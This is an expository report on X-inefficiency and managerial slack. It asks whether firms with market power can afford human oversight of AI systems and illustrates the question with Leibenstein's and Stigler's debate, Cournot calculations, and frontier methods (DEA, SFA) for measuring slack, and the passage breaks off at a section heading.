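# Market Power, Managerial Slack and X-Inefficiency: Can Dominant Firms Keep Paying for Human Oversight?

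## What slack is and how market power could shelter it

X-inefficiency is the gap between a firm's actual cost and the lowest cost at which it could produce the same output. Harvey Leibenstein introduced the term in 1966, and economists have argued ever since about how large the gap is, where it comes from and whether it exists at all. Managerial slack is the part of the gap that comes from managers putting in little effort or spending money on things that do not serve profit. Leibenstein thought that slack grows where competition is weak. If he was right, a dominant firm can go on paying for practices that a firm with strong rivals would have to give up. One of those practices may be human oversight of AI, in which people are paid to check, approve, correct or stop what AI systems do.

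A hypothetical company settles claims for insurers with an AI system that costs $8 a claim to run, including a normal return to investors. It also employs reviewers to check the system's decisions before they go out, which adds $1 a claim. A rival offers the same service without reviewers. If insurers cannot tell the difference, or do not care, the rival can charge $8, and the company must match that price and lose $1 on every claim until it dismisses the reviewers, shrinks or closes. Selection is the economists' term for the shrinking or exit of firms whose costs are too high to compete.

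Now suppose that insurers have no other company to use and the company charges $12. It has market power, the ability to keep its price above its marginal cost (the cost of handling one more claim) without losing most of its customers. With the readers, it earns $3 a claim beyond what it needs to keep capital in the business. Without them, it would earn $4. This surplus is called rent. The readers cost as much as before, but the company can now pay them out of rent and survive. It doesn't have to keep them, though, and its owners may prefer to earn the extra $1 a claim.

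Selection is likely to eliminate human oversight because buyers rarely see it and may gain little from it. The insurer buys a decision and rarely watches how the company reaches it. The errors a reader would have caught may be rare, may surface years later, and may hurt the claimant more than the insurer, but the company must pay the reader's wages every month. As the AI system improves, each paid hour of reading catches fewer errors. Selection is less likely to eliminate human checks where buyers insist on them or the law requires them of every firm, because a rival then gains nothing by leaving them out.

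### Hicks and the quiet life

The idea that monopolists take it easy is older than Leibenstein's term. In a 1935 survey of monopoly theory in *Econometrica*, the British economist John Hicks remarked that the greatest reward of monopoly is a quiet life. Pradhan and Ray's *Rational Inefficiency* (2016) reconstructs his reasoning. The textbook monopolist adjusts output until the revenue from one more unit equals its cost in money. Hicks also counted the monopolist's own trouble and discomfort. If these rise steeply as the monopolist approaches the point of highest profit, he will stop somewhere near that point, and given his own preferences he will be right to. The modern version, the quiet-life hypothesis, holds that managers with market power or protection from takeover take part of the gain as an easier life.

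How much profit a monopolist gives up for a quiet life depends on what it neglects. Small errors in output lose little profit. With a straight-line demand curve, a constant cost per unit and no fixed costs, a monopolist who misses the best output by 10% loses only 1% of the highest possible profit, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Needless spending, however, reduces profit dollar for dollar. Hicks's argument therefore explains careless pricing more easily than a padded payroll. Managers who keep a padded payroll must either like what it buys or dislike the trouble of cutting it.

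### Leibenstein's sum

*Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (Leibenstein, 1966) starts from the puzzle that economists who tried to measure the harm from monopoly had found almost none. Arnold Harberger put it at 0.07% of national product for the United States in 1929, and David Schwartzman at 0.01% for 1954. Both measured allocative inefficiency, the loss that arises when a high price leads people to buy less of a good than they would at a competitive price. Both assumed that every firm, monopolist or not, makes its product as cheaply as it can.

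Leibenstein showed with a short sum why such figures come out small. On a demand diagram the loss is a triangle, with the price gap as one side and the quantity gap as the other, so its area is half the product of the two. Suppose that monopolies produce half of national output, that their prices are 20% too high, and that demand has an elasticity of 1.5, so that each 1% on the price takes 1.5% off the quantity. The quantity gap is then 30%, and the loss comes to

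½ × 0.20 × 0.30 × ½ = 0.015,

or 1.5% of national output. Leibenstein thought even these inputs enormous. The estimates he knew put monopoly prices only about 8% above competitive ones, and with 8% in the formula the loss drops to about a quarter of 1%.

He then asked how much higher a monopolist's costs would have to be to cause the same loss. Excess cost falls on every unit the firm makes, so the loss is a rectangle on the diagram and isn't reduced by multiplying one small fraction by another. If a third of industries are monopolies, costs only 0.3% above the competitive level waste 0.1% of output, which is as much as most of the measured allocative losses. To match the 1.5% calculated above, costs in the monopolised half of the economy would need to be 3% too high, which is easy to imagine in a comfortable firm.

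The triangle may, however, be bigger than Leibenstein allowed. Cowling and Mueller (1978) objected that Harberger had treated the price gap and the quantity gap as independent of each other and had assumed a low elasticity everywhere, which made a small estimate inevitable. The objection also applies to Leibenstein's numbers. A profit-maximizing monopolist sets its price so that the gap between price and marginal cost, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, it would charge three times its marginal cost. A markup of only 20% implies an elasticity of about 6, unless fear of new entrants or regulators holds the price down. Using 6 in the same rough formula gives a loss of 6% of output. The contrast between a trivial triangle and a large rectangle is therefore less secure than it looks, although the rectangle remains and its size is an empirical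 question.

### The evidence he had

For the facts Leibenstein turned to a literature that economists seldom read, the reports of consultants and technical aid teams. His main exhibit came from productivity missions that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, had sent to factories in Asia and the Middle East. The missions rearranged the plant layout, changed work methods, cut waste or introduced payment by results. As far as Leibenstein could tell, they added no capital. He noted that the resulting cost reductions were frequently above 25%. A few of his entries give the range:

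| Operation | Rise in labour productivity | Labour saved per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Moulding railway brake shoes, Burma | 100% | 50% |
| Refrigerator assembly, Israel | 75% | 43% |
| Locomotive maintenance, Thailand | 44% | 31% |
| Printing, Indonesia | 30% | 23% |
| Pottery, Malaya | 20% | 17% |
| Cigarettes, Thailand | 5% | 5% |

The right-hand column expresses the productivity gain as a reduction in the labour needed per unit. If each worker makes twice as much, each unit needs half the labour. The column leaves out materials, so a firm's total cost would have fallen by less than these figures suggest. Some entries also cover a single operation rather than a whole factory.

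Leibenstein was open about the other weaknesses. He had picked a few items per country from a longer table by the economist Peter Kilby, and he wrote that nobody had established that the firms were representative of their economies. But he saw no sign in the reports that the missions had gone looking for easy savings. The more important weakness for this report, which he did not dwell on, is that he did not sort the firms by how much competition they faced. The table is good evidence that a working factory can run at well above its lowest cost, but it does not show whether monopoly was the reason.

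Some of his other cases bear more directly on the role of pressure. When members of the missions returned to certain mills in Pakistan, they found that the managers had gone back to the old methods after the visitors left. Those managers had already used a cheaper method, so ignorance cannot fully explain the lapse. In Egypt, two oil refineries stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years labour productivity in one was nearly double that in the other, until new managers began to close the gap with the same workforce. Leibenstein also cited the organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March for cases in which firms let unit costs rise while profits were high. He called all this "spotty evidence", which seems about right. Leibenstein (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, was bolder and put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times the allocative loss.

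### Why a firm's inputs do not settle its costs

*Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency* (Frantz, 2018) describes how the textbook theory of Leibenstein's day treated a firm like a set of engineering blueprints, where a given quantity of inputs led to one level of output and a given output to one level of cost. Leibenstein offered four reasons why these links are looser in real firms.

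Labour contracts are incomplete. An employer buys hours, but the work done in each hour depends on custom, supervision and the worker's own judgement. Leibenstein (1980), in *Microeconomics and the X-Efficiency Theory*, retold a story from Eleanor Dulles, who worked in a New York hairnet factory around 1920. The owner never came to the factory and just collected the money. Dulles persuaded the manager to try offering workers 30 to 40% more in wages for 50% more production. Output rose at once, so the same women could have been producing more all along.

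Production methods are also only partly known. Managers know what their present arrangement yields but can only guess what a different one would yield, and finding out takes effort. Some inputs have no proper market. A firm cannot simply buy good management, for example, and in some countries it can borrow only through family connections. Finally, rival firms that depend on one another and face an uncertain future often cooperate tacitly and copy each other's techniques, so none of them finds out how cheaply the work could be done.

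All this leaves people some choice about how hard to work, and Leibenstein's theory describes how they use it. He argued that when competitive pressure is light, many people will trade some effort, searching and control of other people's activities for less strain and friendlier relations. They make this trade less often as pressure increases, because they lose more by it. A later passage, which Marginal Revolution's *X-inefficiency is an underrated idea* (2021) reprints, adds that conscience also plays a part, as people compromise between how they would like to behave and how they feel they ought to.

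The item about controlling other people's activities applies to oversight, because checking is a form of control. A reviewer who overrules an AI system's decision makes work for colleagues and has to defend the judgement. On Leibenstein's account, people avoid this sort of friction when nobody presses them. A firm sheltered from competition could therefore keep paying its reviewers for years while their reviews grew careless.

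Leibenstein's formal model also makes it hard to explain slack by monopoly alone, because it contains no monopolist. It has many firms, each too small to affect the market price, and each sets its own costs based on the industry's average cost in the previous period. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every firm brings its unit cost to $30 plus half of last year's average. If the average starts at $80, it falls to $70, then $65, then $62.50, and settles at $60. It stays there even if a determined engineer could get the cost down to $45, because no firm sees its rivals doing better. This kind of slack depends on shared habits. If every firm in a trade employs readers, none feels much pressure to stop, but if a few dismiss theirs, the average cost will fall and others will follow. Market power can slow that process, since a dominant firm has less reason to watch the average.

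### Stigler's objection

George Stigler, a defender of standard price theory, replied in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that what Leibenstein called waste is the production of something else that people want. A worker who takes long breaks produces fewer goods and more leisure. If leisure counts as output, Stigler argued, the inefficiency disappears, because the same inputs have produced a different mix. According to Peped's *What is X efficiency?* (2016), he also argued that firms' costs differ because their information differs and because owners have trouble writing contracts that make managers and workers act in the owners' interests, and that economists should study those causes before they blame waste.

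Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, took Stigler to be calling X-efficiency an illusion and accused him of falling back on nonscientific appeals. The underlying dispute was about whether people maximise anything at all. In his 1982 recollections, Leibenstein described managers, "presumably reasonable men", who heard of apparently costless improvements and never introduced them. One can always answer that such managers were maximising something the observer failed to notice. *X-Efficiency and Technical Efficiency*, a paper on measuring efficiency, treats that answer as an easy escape route, because no observation could count against it. That criticism is fair, but the improvements Leibenstein described were only apparently costless. An improvement that costs the firm nothing may still put its manager through a month of quarrels with the foremen, and Hicks would have counted those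 quarrels against it.

More data did not end the argument over X-efficiency. Frantz (2012), in *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, counted over 100 studies from 1997 to 2011 alone with results consistent with X-efficiency, but conceded that a committed neoclassical economist could explain them away. In his 2018 article, he wrote that such studies rarely tested the psychological causes. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, judges that Stigler's "brilliance and bluster" mostly won over the profession, although Leibenstein's response was well reasoned. Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, thinks the two men were largely talking at cross purposes.

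For the question of whether human oversight can survive, much of the disagreement between Leibenstein and Stigler is about terminology. Both would agree that a firm can spend more than it needs to on making the product it sells. Stigler's version has an advantage because anyone using it has to ask who is getting what for the money, and any surplus that goes to leisure is not available for oversight.

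### Waste, discretionary spending and spending that pays

The claims company's readers cost $1 a claim. If they catch one serious error in every 200 claims, and each error would have cost the company $300 in refunds, legal fees and lost contracts, they save the company $1.50 a claim. That is more than they cost, so a manager who cared only about profit would keep them.

Suppose instead that an error costs the company only $100. The readers now save 50 cents a claim but cost a dollar. If managers keep the readers anyway, because they do not want to wrong claimants or because they like to run a careful firm, paying them is discretionary spending, which managers choose even though it lowers profit. Managerial theories of the firm treat such preferences as goals that managers pursue alongside profit. Paying the readers is waste if they approve every decision unread, nobody in charge particularly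 wants them there, and they stay because dismissing them would be unpleasant.

An accountant would record the same wages in every case. To tell the cases apart, one has to ask whether profit, counting future losses, would rise if the readers stopped work and, if so, whether anyone in charge would object to their going. The answers may not be obvious even to the company. Pradhan and Ray cite the economist Peter Bogetoft, who suggested that some apparent slack is a kind of fringe benefit, such as extra pay that keeps workers loyal, and is part of the firm's long-run plan. Such spending may well raise profit over ten years even though it looks like slack in this year's accounts.

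The sorting also doesn't show what oversight is worth to anyone else. If an error does $300 of harm to a claimant and the company bears only $100 of it, the readers prevent $1.50 of harm for each dollar of wages but still lose the company money. This kind of oversight is most at risk from strong rivals, because competition gives a firm no reason to keep checks whose benefits go mostly to outsiders. It does give a firm a reason to keep checks that pay for themselves, though a firm short of cash may cut those too.

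Market power lets a firm fund discretionary oversight, but it also lets the firm waste money and can let it neglect checks that would have been profitable. Leibenstein's 1966 article cites a study of about 600 British consulting jobs in which clients earned an average return of around 200% on the fees. He was surprised that more firms did not hire consultants, and suspected that managers see no need for outside advice while things are going reasonably well. A dominant firm whose AI system seems to be working might pass up useful human checks for the same reason.

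The readers can also move from one category to another even if their number and pay stay the same. If the AI system improves until only one claim in 2,000 contains a serious error, readers who saved the company $1.50 a claim now save it 15 cents. Their jobs then depend on whether someone with the power to keep them wants to, and whether the company can afford it.

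## Working out whether a firm can afford human oversight

A firm can afford human oversight if, after paying the full cost, it still earns enough to keep its capital in the business. This is easier to judge than whether the people in charge will want to pay, because it is mostly arithmetic once the cost of oversight is known.

### What oversight costs

The cost of human oversight includes reviewers' wages and depends on how closely they are expected to check the system. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. While the European Commission was preparing the law, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that this would cost €7,764 for an average system. Of this, €6,400 pays for a tenth of a data scientist's time over a year, €500 is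 for extra software, and €864 covers 27 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, including training. The total is 4.6% of the €170,000 they assumed the system cost to develop. This percentage is of little use for judging whether a firm can afford oversight, because the firm pays its overseers out of what the system earns, which may be far more or far less than it cost to build.

A tenth of a data scientist's time is about 170 hours a year. If the system decides 100,000 cases a year, that is about six seconds a case, enough to watch for odd patterns but not to read the files. Having someone spend two minutes on every case would take about 3,300 hours a year, or two full-time reviewers, and cost about €107,000 at €32 an hour. Renda and colleagues warned that the human oversight requirement did not fit their standard cost tables. The arrangements they had in mind ranged from a person who approves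 each decision to a stop button in a driverless car. Most of the experts at a workshop they held also thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

Human review may not be worth much if a firm saves money by rushing it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were four small workshops about designing better software, so they don't show how many errors rushed reviewers miss. Still, a firm that budgets only a few seconds a case probably shouldn't count on the benefits of careful reading.

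The cost of oversight also includes other people's time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that effective oversight often needs several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI-written report, a developer might watch for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy, and a compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining. All of them need training, perhaps more than once. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems erodes the skills overseers need. If this is right, a firm must keep paying to maintain those skills for as long as it keeps the reviewers.

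Oversight can also slow a firm down and reduce its output. In Renda and colleagues' summary of responses to the Commission's consultation, some respondents warned that human involvement does harm where speed is essential, as in avoiding an accident, and that people sometimes make accurate results worse. A firm should therefore count any discount that buyers demand for slower service, any sales it loses because reviewers cannot keep up, and the correct decisions that reviewers overturn.

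### What one company did when the reviewing piled up

The best figures on review load come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output, which he measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

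The company let the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fall from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests had tripled, so people still reviewed more than twice as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Among changes that received a written human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because more of its changes skipped written human review.

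The company could probably have afforded more human review. Its spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and it set no limit on such spending. At an assumed $100 an hour, the increase would pay for about eight hours of reviewing per developer each month, or 11 minutes for every pull request. However, finding experienced reviewers may have been harder than paying them, and He and colleagues do not report the company's profits. The company's managers may also have thought the missing reviews were not worth much, because the share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise. Managers can see that measure, although it misses many defects.

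### One firm with oversight among rivals without it

How much human oversight a firm can afford depends on its rivals, and a model published by the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838 can be used to calculate the effect. Several firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make. Let the price be P = a − Q, where Q is the total output of all firms, so each extra unit lowers the price by 1. Before any spending on oversight, every firm has a marginal cost of c and a fixed cost of 150, which includes a normal return to investors. Let a − c = 100. One firm spends 5 per unit on human oversight, its rivals spend nothing on it, and buyers do not care whether a firm has it.

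When a firm selling q units adds one more, it receives the price P for that unit but loses 1 on each of the others. It therefore expands until P − q equals its cost per unit. At that point its output equals its margin per unit, and its profit is q² − 150.

Each rival makes P − c units, and the firm with oversight makes 5 fewer. The total for n firms is therefore Q = n(P − c) − 5. Putting this into the demand equation gives a price that exceeds c by 105/(n + 1). The firm with oversight makes 5 units fewer than this number, which is (100 − 5n)/(n + 1), and its profit is

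((100 − 5n)/(n + 1))² − 150.

| Number of firms | Profit of the only firm with oversight | Profit of each firm if none has oversight | Profit of each firm if all have oversight | Most the only firm with oversight could pay per unit and survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,106 | 2,350 | 2,106 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 750 | 961 | 853 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 302 | 475 | 414 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 106 | 250 | 211 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 128 | 101 | 5.3 |
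| 6 | −50 | 54 | 34 | 2.4 |

With no rivals, the firm can pay for oversight many times over. With four rivals it just survives, and with five it loses 50. If it then gave up oversight, it would earn 54, like every other firm. It can pass little of its extra cost on to buyers, because with six firms in the market, its spending of 5 per unit on oversight raises the price by only 0.7. The firm may still stay open for a time despite the loss. Its revenue exceeds its running costs by 100, so if it has already committed itself to the fixed cost, say by signing a lease, it does better to keep operating until the lease ends.

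The monopolist can pay for oversight and survive, but it would earn 2,350 instead of 2,106 if it dropped oversight, a gain of 244. The firm with five rivals would gain 104, less than the monopolist, because it would save 5 per unit on far fewer units. Predicting that a monopolist will keep paying for reviewers therefore requires a reason other than survival, such as managers who want to keep them.

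It also matters whether the cost of oversight is fixed or rises with output. In a market of six firms where only one pays for oversight, that firm could afford a monitoring team with a fixed cost of up to 54, or about 3.8 for each of the 14 units it would sell. It could afford only 2.4 per unit for reviewers whose hours rise with output, because a per-unit cost also leads it to sell less and its rivals to sell more. So the small team that Renda and colleagues priced is more likely to survive competition than reviewers who read every case, even if both would initially cost the same.

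The number of firms among which one with oversight can survive depends on the fixed cost and on how the firms compete, so five is not a general rule. If the fixed cost were 50 instead of 150, the firm with oversight could survive among seven. If firms selling identical products undercut each other on price, a single rival is enough to make oversight unaffordable, as in the claims example, where the rival could charge $8. It also matters who could enter. In the market with five firms, a newcomer without oversight would earn 75 and push the firm that has it from a profit of 6 to a loss of 50, so that firm can afford oversight only while something keeps the newcomer out.

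### When rivals pay too, or the reviewers earn their keep

Suppose that a law makes every firm pay the oversight cost of 5 per unit. With six firms, each earns 34 and survives. The total cost of oversight is much higher than when one firm paid alone, but the price now rises by 4.3, so buyers bear most of it. Firms in a fairly competitive market can therefore afford a practice that would ruin any one of them if it adopted it alone.

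However, the law has to be enforceable, because if one of the six firms secretly stopped paying for oversight while the others complied, its profit would rise from 34 to 169. A law can also push out firms that were only just surviving. If there were seven firms, each would earn 6 without oversight but lose 9 with it, and one would have to leave.

A firm may also keep oversight without help from the law. The example has so far treated oversight as pure cost, but reviewers prevent losses such as refunds and lawsuits. If they save the firm at least 5 per unit in losses that its rivals still bear, oversight pays for itself, and a firm that cares only about profit will keep it however many rivals it has. A firm may still be able to afford oversight that saves somewhat less. If reviewers save 3 per unit, their net cost is 2 per unit, and a firm that is the only one of six with oversight earns 8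 instead of losing 50.

### How long the money lasts

People sometimes say that a dominant firm can pay for oversight indefinitely. To check this, take the firm's margin, meaning the share of revenue left after every cost except oversight, with a normal return to investors among the costs. Suppose that the margin is 20% now and falls by 2 percentage points a year, and that oversight takes 5% of revenue. The firm can pay until the margin reaches 5%, which happens after

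(20 − 5) / 2 = 7.5 years.

"Indefinitely" would be right only if the margin stopped falling before it got down to 5%.

Published accounts overstate how long a firm can keep paying for oversight, because operating margins do not deduct the return that shareholders require. If the 20% is an operating margin and shareholders require 6 points of it, the firm has 14 points left and can pay for oversight for only 4.5 years.

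Oversight may also take a growing share of revenue. When AI gets cheaper and competition pushes prices down, reviewers' wages may not fall too. The claims company's reviewers cost $1 a claim, which is about 8% of a $12 price but 20% of a $5 price. If oversight starts at 5% of revenue and its share rises by one point a year while the margin falls by two, the firm can afford oversight for only five years.

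Margins can also fall suddenly. In the Cournot example, the profit of a monopolist that pays for human oversight drops from 2,106 to 750 when one rival enters. For a firm that depends on a patent or an exclusive contract, the expiry date may be a better guide to future margins than the recent trend.

The firm in the original calculation could keep its reviewers for a while after 7.5 years. Without them, it would not fall to break-even until year ten. If revenue is steady, keeping them for those last two and a half years would lead to total losses of about 6% of one year's revenue. In the first 7.5 years, the firm would have earned a surplus of about 56% of a year's revenue after paying for oversight. It could cover the later losses with a ninth of that surplus, if its owners had let it set that much aside.

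## Measuring slack with frontier methods

A firm's profits show how much it could spend on reviewers, but not how much slack it already has. Measuring slack requires knowing the lowest cost at which the firm could produce its output, which company accounts don't report. Economists estimate that cost from comparable firms. The best performers define an efficiency frontier, which is the lowest cost, or highest output, that their results show is possible. Economists then measure how far each firm falls short of that frontier.

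The idea comes from Michael Farrell, a Cambridge economist. His interest in how businesses set prices led him to it in 1957, as Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell recount in *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (2004). Farrell compared firms by the inputs they use per unit of output. Suppose that four firms settle insurance claims with human review and computing, and that they use these amounts for every 100 claims:

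| Firm | Hours of review | Units of computing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 6 |

D uses as much computing as A and twice as much review. On a graph of the firms' inputs, every point on the straight line from the origin to D has D's mix of inputs, in smaller amounts nearer the origin. The line crosses the segment joining A and B at 2.67 hours of review and 4 units of computing, which is D's target. D's technical efficiency is the target amount of either input divided by the amount D uses, which for computing is 4/6 = 0.67. By the standard of A and B, D could settle its claims with a third less of both inputs.

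No firm operates at the target, but Farrell's method assumes that a firm could blend A's and B's ways of working. A company that handled a third of its claims the way A does and two thirds the way B does would use the target's 2.67 hours and 4 units of computing per 100 claims.

### Data envelopment analysis

With only four firms and two inputs, slack can be measured on a graph with a ruler. For larger problems, Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, turned Farrell's measure into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve easily. They had in mind public programmes such as schools, whose outputs, including test scores and pupils' attitudes, have no market price. Their method became known as data envelopment analysis (DEA).

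DEA looks for the blend of firms that produces at least as much as the firm under study with the smallest possible fraction, θ, of its inputs. Write x for inputs, y for outputs, and λ for the amount of each firm in the blend. For firm 0, the programme is:

minimise θ

subject to Σ λⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ θxᵢ₀ for every input i,

Σ λⱼyᵣⱼ ≥ yᵣ₀ for every output r,

and λⱼ ≥ 0 for every firm j.

The sums run over all the firms. If 100 claims count as one unit of output, the programme for D becomes:

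2λA + 3λB + 6λC + 4λD ≤ 4θ (review)

6λA + 3λB + 2λC + 6λD ≤ 6θ (computing)

λA + λB + λC + λD ≥ 1 (claims)

The solution is λA = 1/3, λB = 2/3 and θ = 2/3, with nothing from C or D. To check that no smaller θ will do, multiply the review line by 3 and add the computing line:

12λA + 12λB + 20λC + 18λD ≤ 18θ.

The λs add up to at least 1, so the left side is at least 12, and θ cannot be below 12/18.

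The 3 in this check is the value of an hour of review in units of computing. At that value, D's inputs are worth 18 and those of A and B are worth 12. Charnes and colleagues showed that DEA always gives a firm the weights that make its score as high as possible, so unfavourable weights can't explain D's low score. With equal weights, for example, D would score only 0.6, because its inputs would add up to 10 and B's to 6.

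A firm can score 1 and still waste inputs. A firm with 7 hours of review and 2 units of computing would score 1, because no other firm uses less computing, yet it uses one more hour of review than C. Charnes and colleagues therefore call a firm efficient only if it scores 1 and could not cut any single input or raise any single output.

A firm can score 1 and still have high costs. If an hour of review costs $40 and a unit of computing $10, A spends $140 per 100 claims, B $150, D $220 and C $260. C scores 1 but spends more than D because it relies heavily on review, the more expensive input. Farrell called this a failure of price efficiency. D's overall efficiency is 140/220, or 0.64, which is its technical score of 0.67 multiplied by a price score of 0.95. Measuring the whole cost gap therefore requires input prices as well as quantities.

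Leibenstein relied on consultants' reports in 1966, but in *Empirical Estimation and Partitioning of X-Inefficiency* (1992), he and Maital used DEA to measure X-inefficiency and divide it into parts.

### Stochastic frontier analysis

DEA counts the whole distance from the frontier as inefficiency, so a well-run firm that has a bad year looks the same as a badly run one. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, gave the example of a farmer who loses a crop to drought. The farmer is unlucky, but the older methods would have called him inefficient. Their alternative, stochastic frontier analysis or SFA, makes room for luck. For a firm's cost, the equation is

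ln cost = frontier + v + u.

The frontier is the logarithm of the lowest cost the analyst would expect, given the firm's output and the prices it pays. The term v is noise, such as luck and data errors, which can raise or lower cost, while u is inefficiency, which can only raise it. Analysts usually assume that v is normal with standard deviation σv. For u they often choose a half-normal distribution, which is the distribution of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σu. They then choose the frontier, σv and σu that make the observed costs most likely. Because the noise is symmetric, a long tail of high-cost firms indicates inefficiency.

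This yields a residual for each firm, ε = v + u, but doesn't say how much of it is u. Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues (1982), in *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function*, solved that problem by working out the average value of u among firms with a given residual. pyStoNED's *JLMS estimator*, a page of software documentation, gives the version for costs:

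E[u | ε] = μ* + σ* × φ(μ*/σ*) / Φ(μ*/σ*),

where μ* = εσu² / (σu² + σv²) and σ*² = σu²σv² / (σu² + σv²). Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of the given point.

Suppose σu = 0.2, σv = 0.1 and a firm's residual is 0.25. Then μ* = 0.25 × 0.04/0.05 = 0.20, and σ* is about 0.089. The last term adds only 0.003, so expected u is about 0.20 and the firm's cost is about 22% above the frontier. Without an allowance for noise, the same residual would put the firm's cost 28% above the frontier.

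The 22% estimate sits in the middle of a wide range. Under the same assumptions, a 95% interval for u runs from about 0.04 to 0.38, so the firm's cost could be 4% to 46% too high. Adding more firms to the sample would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from inferring one firm's inefficiency from a single residual. Jondrow and colleagues found the same problem in data on 111 American power plants. Average inefficiency was about 0.096, and the 95% interval for the worst plant ran from 0.27 to 0.47, which is enough to call that plant inefficient but not to say precisely by how much.

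### How the results depend on the analyst's choices

DEA scores can change a lot when the analyst alters the sample or the assumptions. D's score is a simple example:

| Change | D's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Leave out A | 0.75 |
| Leave out B | 0.80 |
| Record half of B's true inputs by mistake | 0.38 |
| Make D twice the size of each rival and assume variable returns to scale | 1.00 |

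The mistake about B would also pull A and C down from 1 to 0.75. Analysts can catch such errors by removing one frontier firm at a time and rechecking the records of any firm whose removal changes many scores.

The problem in the last row of the table particularly affects dominant firms. The programme above assumes constant returns to scale, so it can scale any blend up or down. To allow for variable returns, the analyst requires the λs to add up to exactly 1, which stops DEA from comparing a large firm with a scaled-up copy of a small one. But *Data envelopment analysis with common-denominator ratio variables* (2026) points out that the firm with the best figure for any one input or output then always gets a perfect score. The dominant firm often has the largest output, so its score may show only that it has no rival of its size. Running DEA under both assumptions will reveal this. To fix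 it, the analyst can compare the dominant firm with similar firms in other countries, or compare its own offices with each other.

DEA also overstates firms' efficiency when there are few firms or when the analyst counts many inputs and outputs, because each firm can then look unusual in some way. In an artificial example with nine firms and one input in *A Unified Maximum-Margin Framework for Data Envelopment Analysis* (2026), the standard method gave four firms the top score. The paper's modified method separated the four by only about 0.01, and its scores depend on a setting the analyst chooses. Differences that small are weak evidence of which firm has more slack.

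The most consequential assumption in SFA is how much of the variation is noise. If σu were 0.1 and σv 0.2, the reverse of the values above, the same residual of 0.25 would imply costs only 10% too high. The amount of noise is hard to estimate from small samples. Aigner and colleagues tested their method on simulated samples of 50 observations. In one set of tests, where noise was somewhat larger than inefficiency, the estimate of σu² averaged 0.12, although the true value was 0.41. Estimation would be much harder in an industry with only a handful of AI firms.

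One simple check is the skew of the residuals. SAS's *Stochastic Frontier Production and Cost Models* notes that inefficiency should skew them upward in a cost model. If they skew downward, the analyst should suspect a badly specified frontier or an unlucky sample before concluding that every firm is efficient.

The distribution chosen for u matters most for the firms with the highest costs. Stata, a statistics package, offers half-normal, exponential and truncated-normal versions. Switching from the half-normal to an exponential distribution with the same mean barely changes the estimated excess cost of a firm with a residual of 0.25, but raises it from 62% to 71% for a firm with a residual of 0.6. The formula can matter too. *Regularized Conditional Estimators* (2021) proposed alternatives to the Jondrow formula that gave substantially different results for highly inefficient companies,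 which are the most important ones to measure in a study of slack.

Data from several years make it easier to separate inefficiency from noise. Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, made the case for panel data, which follow the same firms over time. Suppose the residual of 0.25 were a firm's average over nine years, with constant inefficiency and independent noise each year. The range for its excess cost would narrow from 4–46% to about 20–36%.

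However, analysts using panel data must decide how to treat lasting differences between firms. If the analyst counts them all as inefficiency, a firm that handles unusually difficult claims will always look inefficient. If the analyst instead gives each firm its own permanent cost level, that level absorbs a dominant firm's chronic slack, along with any steady spending on oversight. Some newer models try to separate persistent from temporary inefficiency, but persistent slack and a permanently harder job can look alike in the accounts. Among the power plants, the 20 most efficient dated from 1959 on average and the five least efficient from 1951, so some of the measured inefficiency may have been old equipment. *A Model for Technical Inefficiency Effects in a Stochastic Frontier Production Function* lets inefficiency depend on characteristics such as age, which helps if the analyst has recorded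 them.

Acerenza and Rosas (2026), in *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier*, say that work on stochastic frontiers largely lacks proper sensitivity analysis, and they offer a way to test how much a conclusion depends on the assumed distributions of noise and inefficiency. The analyst starts with a conclusion, such as that a firm's efficiency is at least 0.7. She then lets the true distributions depart from the assumed ones by given amounts and calculates the lowest efficiency that would still be possible. The breakdown frontier marks the largest combinations of departures at which the conclusion still holds. To test a claim that a firm is wasteful, she would calculate the highest possible efficiency instead.

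### How far the methods agree

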